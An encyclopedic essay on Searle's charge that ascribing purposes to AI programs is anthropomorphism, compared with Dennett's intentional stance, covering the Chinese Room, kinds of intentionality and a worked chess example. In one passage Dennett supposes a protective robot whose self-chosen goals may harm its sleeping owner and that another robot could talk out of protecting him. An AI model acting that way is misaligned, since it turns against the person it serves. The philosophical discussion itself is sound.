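# Searle's charge of anthropomorphism toward AI programs, and the intentional stance

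## Searle's comparison with the angry driver

In the philosophy of artificial intelligence, the charge of anthropomorphism is the claim that people who ascribe purposes to a complex AI program make the same mistake as a driver who shouts at a car that will not start. The driver briefly believes the car is trying to thwart him, but it has no purposes, only a fault such as a flat battery. On this view, a chess player who says a program is trying to trap her queen is just as mistaken, however much more complex her machine is than a car.

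The comparison is attributed to the philosopher John Searle, but its source is uncertain. *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980), the article that made his attack on AI famous, mentions a car but not an angry driver. Searle uses the car and an adding machine as examples of things that understand nothing: "they are not in that line of business." The driver may come from a lecture or from another of his writings. Until someone identifies the passage, it is safer to describe the comparison as credited to Searle than to present it as his own words.

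Searle, an American philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that running a program is never enough for having a mind. His opponent in this dispute, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, held that treating a system as a rational agent is a sound way to predict what it will do, and that where this works well enough, there is no further fact about whether the system really has beliefs.

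### The terms of the dispute

Philosophers use the word intentionality for the property of being about something. A belief that it is raining is about the rain. Searle counted beliefs, desires and intentions as intentional states, but not anxiety or depression that is not directed at anything. The word can confuse newcomers, because an intention is only one kind of intentional state. The driver has an intention when he aims to be at work by nine. If he believes that the road is icy, that belief also has intentionality, although he intends nothing by it.

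"Purpose" has two senses. A car has a purpose in the sense that its makers built it to carry people, while a driver has one in the sense that he wants to get to work and acts accordingly. Nobody denies that programs, like cars, serve their makers' purposes. The angry driver treats his car as if it had an aim of its own, and the dispute about AI programs is over whether they have aims of their own.

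An ascription is a statement that a system has a mental state, such as a belief, desire or purpose. "The program wants my queen" is an ascription, whether or not it is true. Anthropomorphism is the ascription of human mental states to something that is not human, as when a sailor calls the sea cruel. Searle's charge of anthropomorphism also implies that the ascription is mistaken. Someone can therefore admit to anthropomorphism in the first sense and still ask what the mistake was.

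In his 1980 article, Searle argued against a thesis he called strong AI, which he explained using a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, a reader answers no, though this isn't stated in the story. Schank's program could give the same answer because it had a representation of what people generally know about restaurants.

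According to weak AI, a program of this kind is a tool that psychologists can use to state and test hypotheses about how readers fill such gaps. According to strong AI, the program literally understands the story, and its workings explain how people understand it. More generally, strong AI is the thesis that running the right program is enough for having a mind. Searle did not object to weak AI, and he did not attribute the strong claims to Schank himself. The same program, giving the same answers about the hamburger, can illustrate both views, because neither term refers to how capable a program is.

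### The argument behind the comparison

Set out in steps, the charge is this:

1. Ascribing purposes to the car is natural, but the ascription is false.
2. Ascribing purposes to an AI program has the same source.
3. Nothing in the program makes the ascription literally true.
4. So ascribing purposes to the program is anthropomorphism too.

Hardly anyone would dispute the premise that the car doesn't hate its driver. The driver himself takes the accusation back once he has calmed down and opened the bonnet. But a driver who mutters that the car hates him, and means only that he has had bad luck with it, has made no mistake. He is mistaken only if he means it literally, even for a few seconds.

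Searle granted that people often talk about artifacts in mental terms. They say that an automatic door "knows" from its light sensor that it should open, that an adding machine knows how to add but not how to divide, and that a thermostat perceives that the room has grown colder. If the defenders of strong AI had meant no more than this, he thought, there would have been nothing to discuss. He chose as his opponents Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two early AI researchers who had written in 1963 that the cognition they claimed for computers was exactly the same as that of human beings. The charge of anthropomorphism applies to people who speak as literally as that, and not to a chess player who knows that she is using a figure of speech about a program.

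Premise 2 is a psychological claim, and Searle's article gives it less support than one might expect. Searle argued that we naturally attribute our purposes to tools such as doors and thermostats because tools are extensions of those purposes. This suits a thermostat, which a householder installs to keep the room warm. It doesn't suit the angry driver, who sees in the car a purpose opposite to the one he bought it for. Searle gave a further explanation for how we talk about computers, which was a residue of behaviourism, the doctrine that mental states are just patterns of behaviour. Because a computer can match people's inputs and outputs, we are tempted to suppose that similar mental states lie between them. A car that won't start doesn't match a person in this way, so the driver's outburst may need a third explanation.

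Even if the ascription to the program had exactly the same source as the driver's, that would not show that it is false. People presumably ascribe purposes to their neighbours out of much the same habit, and their neighbours do have purposes. A common source could explain why people persist in an error, once someone has shown that it is an error. The conclusion therefore depends on premise 3.

### Whether a program can make the ascription true

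Searle supports premise 3 with a thought experiment, the Chinese Room, which has become one of the best-known arguments in recent philosophy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for correlating it with the first, then a third with rules for handing certain symbols back. The rules identify symbols only by their shape. He doesn't know that the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, or that they call the symbols he hands back answers and the English rules the program.

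In time he gets so good at this that no one outside could tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still does not understand a word. He is doing everything a computer does when it runs the program. Searle concluded that if running the program gives the man no understanding of Chinese, it gives the computer none either. The computer has a syntax, meaning rules for handling symbols by their form, but no semantics, so the symbols do not stand for anything to it.

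This argument is about understanding, whereas the driver and the chess player ascribe purposes, so it needs one more step. Purposes in their sense are also intentional states. To be trying to trap a queen, a system must be in some state that is about the queen, so if running a program does not give a system states that are about anything, it does not give it purposes either. Searle took this step himself with the example of a robot. Suppose that some of the symbols entering the room come from a television camera on the robot, and that some of those he hands out drive the motors in its arms and legs. An observer would see the robot reach for a hammer, but Searle, inside the room, does not intend to move the arm because he does not know there is one. He concluded that the robot has no intentional states and moves merely "as a result of its electrical wiring and its program".

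The argument's weak point is the inference from the man to the whole machine. When Searle presented the example at Berkeley, some people answered that the man is only one part of a system that includes the rule book and the scratch paper, and that the system understands Chinese even if he does not. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still understand no Chinese, so nothing in the system could understand it. That conclusion does not follow, because something inside a man can do what he cannot, as a swallowed watch can keep time though the man cannot tell the time by it.

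Searle's better reply was that if having the right inputs and outputs, with a program in between, is enough for understanding, it is hard to explain why the stomach doesn't understand. At some level of description, the stomach processes information and runs any number of programs, but nobody wants to say it understands anything. A defender of strong AI therefore needs a theory of which programs count and why. Searle's demand for such a theory is reasonable, but it does not prove that none could succeed.

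Searle also argued that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody drenched, so there is no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything. The strength of this argument depends on whether mental states are more like rain or more like addition. Simulated rain is not wet, but a machine that simulates adding two and two has presumably added them. Searle denied even this in the sense that interested him. The computer prints "4", he wrote, with no idea that "4" means four. This reply no longer relies on the comparison with other simulations, and the argument depends again on whether handling symbols by their shape could ever amount to meaning something by them.

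Premise 3 is also narrower than it sounds, because Searle did not deny that machines can have purposes. He considered human beings machines, and he thought that an artifact with the same causal powers as a brain could think, even if its chemistry were different. He thought that which materials have those powers was an empirical question. In *Beer Cans & Meat Machines*, a lecture for BBC radio, Searle (1984) repeated his positive claim that the behaviour of the brain's elements causes mental processes. He conceded that most philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers preferred the analogy with the digital computer.

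Searle denied that running a program is enough to produce a mind. He meant his argument to cover every computer simulation of human mental life, however complex the program. The word "complex" in the charge against AI programs therefore makes no difference to whether the charge is true, though complexity may explain why people feel less foolish attributing a mind to a program than to a car.

### A car that fails and a program that works

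There is an obvious difference between the two cases. The driver ascribes a purpose to a machine that has broken down, while the user of a program usually ascribes one to a machine that is working. (Psychologists have tested whether malfunction itself prompts people to see minds in machines.)

The driver's belief that the car wants to make him late doesn't help him predict whether it will start in ten minutes or tell whether the battery needs charging. But a chess player who supposes that the program is trying to capture her queen can work out its likely next moves and move the queen to safety. Dennett based his method of prediction on cases like hers.

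Searle's 1980 examples of a door, an adding machine and a thermostat make a fairer comparison than the angry driver does. These devices work, and a person who talks as though they know something will predict their behavior fairly well. Using a broken-down car instead makes such talk look sillier than it needs to.

An ascription can be useful without being true. John McCarthy, another early AI researcher, had written in 1979 that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle asked his readers to think hard for one minute about what it would take for a hunk of metal on the wall to have real beliefs, which can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious. He wrote that the study of the mind starts from such facts as that humans have beliefs and thermostats do not, and that a theory that denies this is false. He acknowledged that he asserted this without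 argument. McCarthy's readers may want one, but Searle's position is at least consistent, because talking about what a thermostat perceives can be useful even if it perceives nothing.

### Three questions in one comparison

The comparison with the angry driver raises three separate questions: why people ascribe purposes to machines, whether doing so helps them predict what the machines will do, and whether the ascriptions are true. The driver's case makes these questions easy to confuse because all three answers count against his ascription. He makes it out of frustration, it doesn't help him predict anything, and it is false.

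Attributing a mental state can help with prediction even if the attribution is false. If Searle is right, talk of what a thermostat perceives is an example. An attribution made purely out of habit can also be true, as when a woman sees a stranger running down the street and correctly assumes that he wants to catch the bus. A true attribution may still be of little use, since a guard who knows that a prisoner in a locked cell wants to be elsewhere can hardly use this to predict where the prisoner will be tomorrow.

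Some of Searle's critics objected that we know other people's minds only by their behaviour, so we should also attribute a mind to a computer that passes the same tests. He answered that the question was what he ascribes to other people when he says they have mental states, not how he knows that they have them. He also argued that the distinction between the mental and the non-mental must lie in the systems themselves. If it depended on the observer, anyone could count hurricanes as mental and people as not.

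Dennett did not draw such a sharp line between truth and successful prediction. He thought that if treating a system as a rational agent predicts its behavior well enough, no further fact could make it wrong to attribute beliefs and desires to it. He and Searle could have agreed on every fact about why drivers shout at cars and still have disagreed about this.

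## Intrinsic, derived and as-if intentionality

Searle's charge depends on premise 3, the claim that nothing in an AI program makes it literally true that the program has purposes. His critics had pointed out that understanding comes in degrees and suggested that a computer might understand a little. Writing in 1980, Searle agreed that there are degrees, since he understood stories in English, less so in French, even less in German, and not at all in Chinese. But he wrote that the computer's understanding was zero, the same as that of his car and his adding machine.

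Searle says people speak of tools in mental terms because tools are extensions of our purposes. This explanation already depends on a difference between a householder's desire for a warm room and whatever her thermostat gets from that desire. Searle later used separate terms to mark this difference.

### Sorting the examples

Intrinsic intentionality is aboutness that a system has regardless of what any observer thinks of it. Derived intentionality is aboutness that something has because people use it to mean something. It is real intentionality. The word "rain" does mean rain, though only because English speakers use it that way. Searle used the term "as-if intentionality" for cases where a thing only behaves as though it had mental states. The name is a little misleading, since as-if intentionality is not a kind of intentionality.

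A thirsty woman's desire for water has intrinsic intentionality. She would want water just as much if nobody were there to interpret her behaviour.

*Intentionality* (Dennett and Haugeland 1987), an encyclopedia article that sets out the distinction in order to attack it, gives the example of the sentence "Napoleon was exiled to Elba." These ink marks are about Napoleon because people who have beliefs about him use them to communicate. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle held that all linguistic meaning is derived in this way from the mind's intrinsic intentionality, which he considered biologically more basic. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the connection more exactly, saying that the conditions that satisfy a speech act come from those that satisfy the matching mental state. For example, if someone says that it is raining, her statement is true under the same conditions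 as her belief.

When a gardener says that a brown lawn is thirsty, the remark is useful because the grass will recover if he waters it. But the lawn doesn't want anything, and nobody uses it to mean anything, so its intentionality is only as-if. The same is true of a carburettor that "knows" when to enrich the mixture. Engineers designed it to supply more fuel in proportion to air when the engine is cold, but having that function doesn't make it stand for anything.

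A pocket calculator's intentionality may be derived or as-if, depending on what one says about it. The "4" on its display stands for the number four because its users read it that way, so its intentionality is derived. If someone says that the calculator knows that two and two make four, she is ascribing a belief to it, and on Searle's view this intentionality is only as-if.

A chess program likewise has derived intentionality in its symbols and as-if intentionality in its apparent desires. Some of its internal states stand for the positions of the pieces because its programmers set them up to do so. There may even be an entry that means "capture the queen", but that entry is no more a desire than the word "milk" on a shopping list is. Searle held that the program has no intrinsic intentionality. He wrote in 1980 that whatever intentionality computers seem to have is solely in the minds of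 the people who program and use them.

The car that the driver accuses of trying to make him late has only as-if intentionality, although its fuel gauge has the derived kind. The charge of anthropomorphism is about wants, and in that respect the car and the program are in the same position. But the comparison leaves out that something in the program does stand for an exchange of queens when a player says the program is considering one, while nothing in a car that won't start stands for the driver or his appointment.

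### Observer-relative features

Searle called a feature observer-relative if a thing has it only in relation to people who treat or use the thing in a certain way. A stone weighs two kilograms whether or not anyone picks it up, but it is a paperweight only for somebody who uses it as one. It may be true that the stone is a paperweight, but examining the stone alone would not reveal this. Derived intentionality, unlike intrinsic intentionality, is observer-relative in this sense.

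In 1980 Searle took it for granted that a computer manipulates symbols, even if the symbols mean nothing to it. A decade later, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he called this a mistake. The standard definition of computation, which goes back to Alan Turing, refers to operations on 0s and 1s, but a home computer contains only physical states, such as voltages, that engineers have agreed to count as 0s and 1s. The philosopher Ned Block had pointed out that logic gates could also be built from cats, mice and cheese.

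Defenders of the computer model of the mind welcomed such examples because they seemed to show that the material of a computer doesn't matter, just as a carburettor can be brass or steel. Searle thought the comparison failed. Carburettors are defined by a physical effect, which is why nobody claims that you can make one out of pigeons, but something counts as a computer if someone can assign 0s and 1s to its states. He concluded that "computational states are not discovered within the physics, they are assigned to the physics."

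Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern of molecular movement in the wall matched the program's formal structure. He conceded that a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall, for instance by requiring the right causal relations between the program's states. He thought this would not help his opponents, because those states would still be symbols only if an observer treated them as symbols.

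Searle used the Chinese Room to argue that symbols have no meaning in themselves. He later argued that physical states are not symbols in themselves either, and if he was right, this is a more serious problem for strong AI. A program could hardly give a machine intentionality independent of observers if whether the machine is running the program depends on how observers regard it.

But Searle conceded more about the wall than he acknowledged. If a chess player moves her bishop instead of her knight, the computer goes into a different state and makes a different reply. The wall doesn't respond this way, and that difference doesn't depend on an observer. One can therefore agree that people choose the labels "0" and "1" and still hold that the causal organisation they label belongs to the machine. Searle could answer that causal organisation isn't yet meaning, but that answer relies on the Chinese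 Room, so his newer argument cannot replace the older one.

### The link to consciousness

Searle later argued that consciousness, rather than behaviour or a program, makes a state intrinsically about something. Dennett (1993), in *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, quotes the claim, which Searle called the Connection Principle, that "all unconscious intentional states are in principle accessible to consciousness." Dennett illustrates it with his memory of his boyhood home. He seldom thinks of the house, but he can call it to mind, so the brain state that stores the memory is about the house even when he is thinking of something else.

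The principle excludes many of the mental states that cognitive scientists posit. The linguist Noam Chomsky attributed to speakers' brains something like rules about possible grammars, and David Marr, who studied vision, attributed to them an early sketch of the visible scene. Nobody can bring these to mind the way they can recall a childhood home. Searle holds that such states have at best as-if intentionality, and that only neural activity is really there.

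Searle starts from the fact that people want and believe things under one aspect and not another. A man who has never heard of chemistry can want water without wanting H2O, though they are the same stuff. During dreamless sleep, his head contains only neurons and their activity, and Searle thought that nothing in this activity alone could make the man's desire one for water rather than H2O. In his view, it counts as a desire for water because it can become a conscious desire with that aspect.

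Searle's opponents had little sympathy for this. The philosophers Fodor and Lepore wrote in *What Is The Connection Principle?* that his only argument was that he could think of nothing else that would separate real intentionality from the imitation. They put it rudely, but Searle did need a reason for thinking that unconscious brain activity cannot fix an aspect, because cognitive scientists who speak of unconscious representations deny exactly that. Block, in *Consciousness and accessibility*, doubted that many cognitive scientists would care whether Searle called such rules and representations mental.

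Dennett objected with the example of a spider. Suppose neurophysiologists find states in its nervous system that represent the fly's location in the web, the best route to it, and the second-best route. Searle held that a creature is either conscious or not, and admitted that he had no idea whether fleas or snails are conscious. The scientists could then know everything about how the spider finds the fly and still be unable to say whether their talk of routes was literal or figurative. Searle's principle therefore makes purposes as hard to detect as consciousness, though he could accept this because some facts are hard to discover.

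If Searle is right, saying that a chess program "wants my queen" is literally true only if the program is conscious of wanting it or could become so. His charge of anthropomorphism therefore depends on a claim about which machines can be conscious. People who believe that something can pursue an aim without being able to become aware of it will not accept this requirement.

### The Chinese Room as an argument about programs

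As an argument about intrinsic intentionality, the Chinese Room has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A program consists only of syntax.
2. Minds have intrinsic content, so that their states are about things.
3. Syntax is not by itself sufficient for semantics, or meaning.
4. So running a program is not by itself sufficient for having a mind.

To support the distinction between form and content, Searle observed that the belief that it is raining has no particular shape, since people can express it in any number of sentences in different languages. He used the man in the room to support the third premise. The characters the man handles have derived intentionality, because the people outside use them to ask about a hamburger. The man has intrinsic intentionality, but his thoughts are about shapes and about rules written in English. Searle deliberately put something with real intentionality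 inside the system to see whether the program would add any more, and he concluded that it did not.

Some researchers suggested a program that simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. In response, Searle imagined the man in the room working a system of water pipes instead of symbols. Each connection corresponds to a synapse, the man opens and closes valves as the program directs, and the Chinese answers come out at the far end. Searle said that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the simulation reproduces the pattern of firings but not the brain's power to cause mental states. His argument relies heavily on the intuition that plumbing couldn't understand anything, which is weak evidence because nobody has seen plumbing with as many connections as a brain.

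Searle called the third premise a simple logical truth, and on a narrow reading it may be one, since a list of rules about shapes does not imply what the shapes mean. But a running program is a physical machine whose parts act on one another and which may be connected to cameras or motors. Whether such a machine can mean anything is not a question of logic. Searle also imagined the man inside a robot, whose camera and limbs made no difference to him, but this example again rests on what the man fails to understand.

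### Dennett on levels

The systems reply attributes the understanding to the whole system, of which the man is only a part. Searle answered by supposing that the man memorises everything. Some critics then said that the man would contain two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle replied that the two are nothing alike, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle comes after another.

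In a letter published in The New York Review of Books in June 1982, Dennett accused Searle of missing the point about levels. Searle had ridiculed the idea that a man together with some bits of paper could understand Chinese when the man alone did not. Dennett thought the phrase "bits of paper" made the whole system seem hardly bigger than the man. He argued that a program able to handle any conversation would be enormously larger than any yet written, so a fairer picture would be a man together with the Library of Congress and its staff.

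Dennett had said that he understands English and his brain doesn't. Searle joked in reply that one might as well say, "I digest pizza; my stomach and my digestive tract don't." Dennett answered by changing the verb to "enjoy", arguing that it is a waste of time to look for the part of a person that enjoys pizza. He thought it was the same error in reverse to deny that a whole system understands Chinese because none of its parts does.

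In his reply, printed with the letter, Searle granted that levels are real. Water is liquid although no single molecule is, and he regarded mental states as higher-level features of the brain in much the same way. He denied ever having argued from the parts to the whole. His objection was that neither the man nor the whole system has any way to attach meaning to the symbols, and that making the system as big as the Library of Congress doesn't provide one.

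This is a better answer than the memorising man, and it shows how little the systems reply achieves. Even if the man's ignorance doesn't prove that the system is ignorant, someone still has to explain how the system comes to understand anything. Dennett's explanation, so far as he gave one in the letter, was that a program running on a physical computer can really control things, such as an oil refinery. According to Dennett, Searle had admitted in conversation that a program on a silicon chip could in principle control everything a human body does, just as a brain would. Dennett held that a creature with such a chip would have a mind in the only sense that makes sense, and he found it mysterious that brains should have some further power that never shows in behaviour.

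Searle saw no mystery in two systems behaving alike when only one has a mind, since a steam locomotive and an electric one can pull the same train at the same speed by different internal means. (He argued separately that knowing a robot runs on a formal program removes the reason to ascribe a mind to it.) The locomotives show that the same outward effect can have different causes. But an engineer can open them and point to a boiler in one and a motor in the other, whereas Searle could not say what in the brain produces a mind, only that something does.

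In a footnote, Searle traced the whole disagreement to Dennett's belief that nothing literally has intrinsic intentional states. He wrote that this belief left Dennett unable to explain how symbols acquire meaning. Dennett did hold this belief, and he later argued that the mistake was to distinguish intrinsic from derived intentionality.

### A coin machine in Panama

Dennett and Haugeland describe a soft-drink machine built in the United States with a device for accepting quarters (25-cent coins). When someone puts in a quarter, the device enters a state they call Q, which means, in effect, "this is a US quarter". Occasionally a worthless metal slug also produces Q, and then the device has made a mistake. But the laws of physics make the right kind of slug produce Q just as reliably as a quarter does. Entering Q in response to a slug is a mistake only because the people who designed, own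 and use the machine want it to accept quarters.

A shipper then takes the device to Panama. Ordinary vending machines could not tell Panamanian quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 from US quarters, because American mints had struck them from the same stock. In a Panamanian drinks machine, the device works well, accepting quarter-balboas by going into the same physical state as before. A US quarter now counts as a slug. Nothing inside the device has changed, but the state that used to mean a US quarter now means a quarter-balboa.

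According to Dennett, exactly when the meaning changed depends on how the device came to Panama. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise holder chose it because it can pick out quarter-balboas, it was detecting quarter-balboas from the first coin. If it arrived by accident, its first acceptance meant nothing, and it acquired its new function when somebody saw a use for it. In his view, there is no deeper fact about the device to uncover.

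Searle could agree with this, since a coin detector has only derived intentionality. Dennett then said the same about people. Suppose Jones looks out of his window and thinks he sees a horse. Someone then moves him to a planet where another species looks just like horses, and he sees one of those animals. Does he falsely believe that it is a horse, or truly believe that it is one of the local animals? Searle and those who agree with him say that there must be a fact about what Jones believes, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett denied that there must be such a fact, for Jones or for the coin detector.

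Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, gives an example that doesn't require a Twin Earth. People who live near a marsh call the explosive gas they find there "glug", and all the glug they have ever encountered is methane. When a visitor shows them some acetylene, they call it glug too. They are wrong if the word means methane and right if it means gaseous hydrocarbon. Dennett argued that, before anyone teaches them chemistry, there may be nothing about them that settles which it means.

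That is plausible for glug, but it doesn't establish as much as he wanted, because their belief is about a gas in the marsh on either reading. Searle could allow that some beliefs have partly indeterminate content and still maintain that they are about something whether or not anyone interprets them.

Dennett's shopping list is a more direct challenge. The ink on a written list has derived intentionality. Dennett said that if the shopper leaves the paper at home and remembers the items, whatever stores them in her brain has exactly the same status as the ink. One objection is that ink needs a reader who knows what "milk" means. If the memory also needed an inner reader, that reader's understanding would need another reader, and so on without end. Dennett avoided this regress by holding that an item's role in a larger scheme of purposes fixes its meaning, so a stored item needs no inner reader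 if it guides the shopper to the milk. But the entry for the queen in a chess program also has a role, since it guides the program's moves, and on this account it can't be dismissed merely because it has no inner reader.

### Natural selection and human purposes

Dennett still had to explain where the larger scheme of purposes comes from in humans. He asks readers to imagine sleeping in a capsule for more than 400 years so that they can see the twenty-fifth century. To protect the capsule, they might put it inside a robot that can find energy, avoid danger and make its own plans. The robot must also be able to form alliances, because other people's robots may be competing for the same supplies. Since its owner is unconscious, it has to work out its own secondary goals, and some of these may turn out badly for the owner. Another robot might even persuade it to stop protecting its owner.

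Anyone who thinks that artifacts have only derived intentionality must say the same of this robot, since its makers built it to preserve its sleeping owner. But the biologist Richard Dawkins had described humans and other organisms as survival machines for their genes. Dennett argued that if the robot's goals are derived because it exists to protect its owner, then human goals are derived too, because people exist as a result of a process that preserved genes. He knew that genes are stupid and that natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing. But he held that derivation has to stop somewhere, and he thought it better to stop at a mindless process than at minds whose meaning nobody can explain.

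The argument is weakest in its use of the word "derived". In Searle's sense, a sentence has derived intentionality because somebody means something by it, but natural selection doesn't mean anything by people. It is part of the causal explanation of why they have brains that can produce beliefs. A child's brain also owes its existence to her parents, but it doesn't follow that her beliefs are about things only because her parents use her to mean something. Searle compared intentionality with lactation and photosynthesis as biological phenomena, and milk is no less real because natural selection explains why mammals produce it.

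Searle also rejected the biological purposes on which Dennett's argument relies. He held that the heart has various causal relations but no further function, and that people who speak of its function mean the effects that matter to them. If functions are observer-relative, our purposes cannot derive from evolution, because it has none. Dennett objected that aeroplane wings would then really be for flying, because engineers can say so, while an eagle's wings would not really be for anything. A biologist who called them adaptations for flight would be no nearer the truth than one who called them racks for displaying feathers. Many biologists would find that hard to accept. Searle could reply that natural selection did favour eagles that flew well, and that we can state this as a fact about causes without calling it a purpose.

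Searle therefore has to assume that what a person means does not depend on her history, her usefulness or anyone's interpretation of her. If he relies on the Connection Principle, he must also assume that possible consciousness determines what she means. To show that a particular machine lacks intrinsic intentionality, he needs the further claim that the machine has nothing relevant except its program.

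Dennett has to assume that a role in guiding behaviour is enough for meaning and that mindless selection can give something that role. He must also accept that people have no special authority over what their own thoughts mean, since a change of surroundings could alter that meaning without their noticing, as moving to Panama altered what the coin detector's states meant. If he is right, nobody can dismiss a chess program's wants merely by pointing out that someone built it, but it doesn't follow that the program wants the queen in the way its opponent wants to keep her.

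## The intentional stance as a method of prediction

A chess player playing against a program has to work out what it will do next, and she can do this without settling what its internal states are about. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) described three ways of making such predictions, which he called stances. From the physical stance, she predicts the machine's behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of nature. From the design stance, she assumes that it works as designed. From the intentional stance, she treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

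A person can change stances toward a computer at any time without contradicting herself. Dennett suggested the intentional stance for playing against the computer, the design stance for redesigning it, and the physical stance for repairing it. He considered the choice practical, neither right nor wrong in itself.

### One chess position from three stances

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) mentions a computer that won't take a knight because it would later lose a rook. The paper gives no position, but a simple endgame can serve as an example. The program has its king on g8, a rook on d8 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. The player has her king on g1, a knight on d5 and pawns on e4, f2, g2 and h2. It is the program's turn, and it has sixteen legal moves. Its rook can take the knight, but then her pawn on e4 can take the rook.

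To predict the move from the physical stance, the player would need to know the state of every circuit. She would then trace the energy of her last keystroke through the machine until a move appeared on the screen. Dennett thought this would work in principle but would be an enormous and pointless labour. She could even predict faults this way, since the physical stance doesn't assume that anything is working properly. Her prediction would fail if she got a measurement or calculation wrong, or if someone had built in a source of quantum randomness, such as radium. In practice, people use the physical stance on a computer when one obvious condition determines what it will do, for example when it isn't plugged in.

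From the design stance, she can ignore the circuits but needs to know the program. Suppose it counts a pawn as 1, a knight as 3 and a rook as 5. For each of its moves, it checks every possible reply and scores the move by the reply that leaves it worst off in material. It then picks the move with the highest score, choosing at random if several tie. Taking the knight gains 3 and loses 5, so it scores −2. Advancing the f-pawn one or two squares lets her capture it, so either move scores −1. The other thirteen moves all score 0, so she predicts the program will play one of those.

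One of the thirteen moves, rook to c8, is a blunder, because she can then move her knight to e7, where it attacks both the king and the rook, and take the rook on her next turn. The program doesn't look that far ahead, so from the design stance she can predict that it has one chance in thirteen of making this mistake. But her prediction depends on the machine working. If a memory fault changes the knight's value from 3 to 30, the program will take it with the rook.

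From the intentional stance, she doesn't need to know the circuits or the program. She supposes that her opponent wants to win, wants to keep its pieces as a means to winning, and knows the rules and the position. A rational player with these aims wouldn't take the knight or move the rook to c8, so she rules out both moves, which leaves fourteen. Dennett admitted that the method often doesn't single out one move, and claimed only that it can greatly reduce the number worth considering. He thought that in a typical position perhaps half a dozen legal moves have any merit.

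This time she is wrong to rule out c8. The machine is working as designed, but the design is not as good as she assumed. Her prediction could also fail because she has misjudged the program's goal or the information it has, or because she isn't good enough at chess to find the best move.

The design stance works better here only because the program is tiny. Dennett wrote in 1971 that the best chess computers were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. A player's best hope against such a machine was to ask what a good opponent would do.

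### Working out what a system ought to believe and want

Dennett later set out the intentional stance as a procedure:

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its situation and its purpose.
3. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will do what best serves those desires if those beliefs are true.

The word "ought" keeps the predictor from choosing whatever beliefs and desires she likes. Dennett's rule for beliefs is to ascribe all the truths relevant to the system's interests that its experience has made available. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, the predictor credits it with knowing where both are.

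A false belief needs a special explanation, which usually starts from true beliefs. A man may falsely believe there is a snake on the next barstool because he correctly believes he seems to see one. The rule for attributing desires starts with basic ones, such as survival, food and comfort, and adds desires for whatever the system believes will help it get them. A strange or self-destructive desire also needs a special explanation.

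The predictor starts by assuming perfect rationality and lowers her estimate as she learns more. Dennett observed that when someone acts unexpectedly, we first suppose that he didn't hear, or that he wanted something else, and only later doubt that he is rational. Each exception to rationality makes the predictions harder to work out. With enough exceptions, the predictor ends up describing how the system actually responds, which returns her to the design stance.

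Dennett expected the method to work when there is reason to think a system is well designed and the other stances are impractical. He imagined visitors to a distant planet whose inhabitants look nothing like people. If natural selection shaped these creatures, the visitors can predict their behaviour by working out what they need and what information would help them get it. Dennett called this a "conceptually innocent" kind of anthropomorphism. The visitors assume that the creatures perceive, act and are rational, but not that they share human hopes, pleasures or weaknesses.

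He also argued that people use the method even when they claim to avoid it. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner wanted to predict what animals do without mentioning beliefs or desires. Suppose a mouse has learned to take four steps forward and press a bar with its nose to get food, and someone then moves the bar an inch further away. If the mouse has learned a set of bodily movements, it should take four steps and poke its nose into the air. Anyone who supposes that it wants the food expects it to take a fifth step instead.

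But predicting a system's behavior this way teaches us little about what goes on inside it. A player who correctly expects the program to leave her knight alone has not learned how it chose its move. Dennett predicted that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five, and he would have predicted the same of Martians. He assumed they were competent and willing to answer, and didn't need to know how they multiply. He compared ascribing beliefs to taking out a loan of intelligence, which a theorist must repay by explaining the mechanism.

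### Why the lectern doesn't count

Dennett said that the intentional stance works on people, mammals, fish and clams, and even a little on apple trees, which can be described as cautious about concluding that spring has arrived. An electrician had told him that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking second best. Dennett admitted that some of these descriptions were at best useful metaphors, and he asked whether his definition excluded anything.

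Dennett's test case was the lectern in the room where he was speaking. It could be described as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. An agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. If that is enough to make the lectern an intentional system, then everything is an intentional system.

Dennett excluded the lectern because ascribing beliefs and desires to it gives us no predictive power that we didn't already have. We knew it would do nothing, and we made up a belief and a desire to fit. If someone carried it next door, we would have to say that it now wanted to be there, or that it had resisted imperceptibly. A chess player, by contrast, ascribes the desire to win to a program before the game starts, and can use that desire alone to predict moves in positions that neither she nor its programmers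 have seen.

This test depends partly on what the predictor already knows. A householder may find it helpful to think that her thermostat wants the room warmer, while a heating engineer who understands the device can do without the idea. Dennett replied that people are free to adopt the stance or not, but how well it works when they do is an objective matter. (Whether knowing the mechanism makes the ascription false is a further question.)

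Dennett did not always insist on the word "belief". In 1971 he wrote that speaking of a computer's "belief-analogues" instead of its beliefs makes no difference to the predictions. Years later, in Philosophy Now, he put quotation marks around what a thermostat "wants" and what a chess computer "knows". But in 1981 he claimed that any system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and in quantity from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense. This is a much stronger claim than that the method is useful, and a chess player can use the method without accepting it.

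### McCarthy's thermostat

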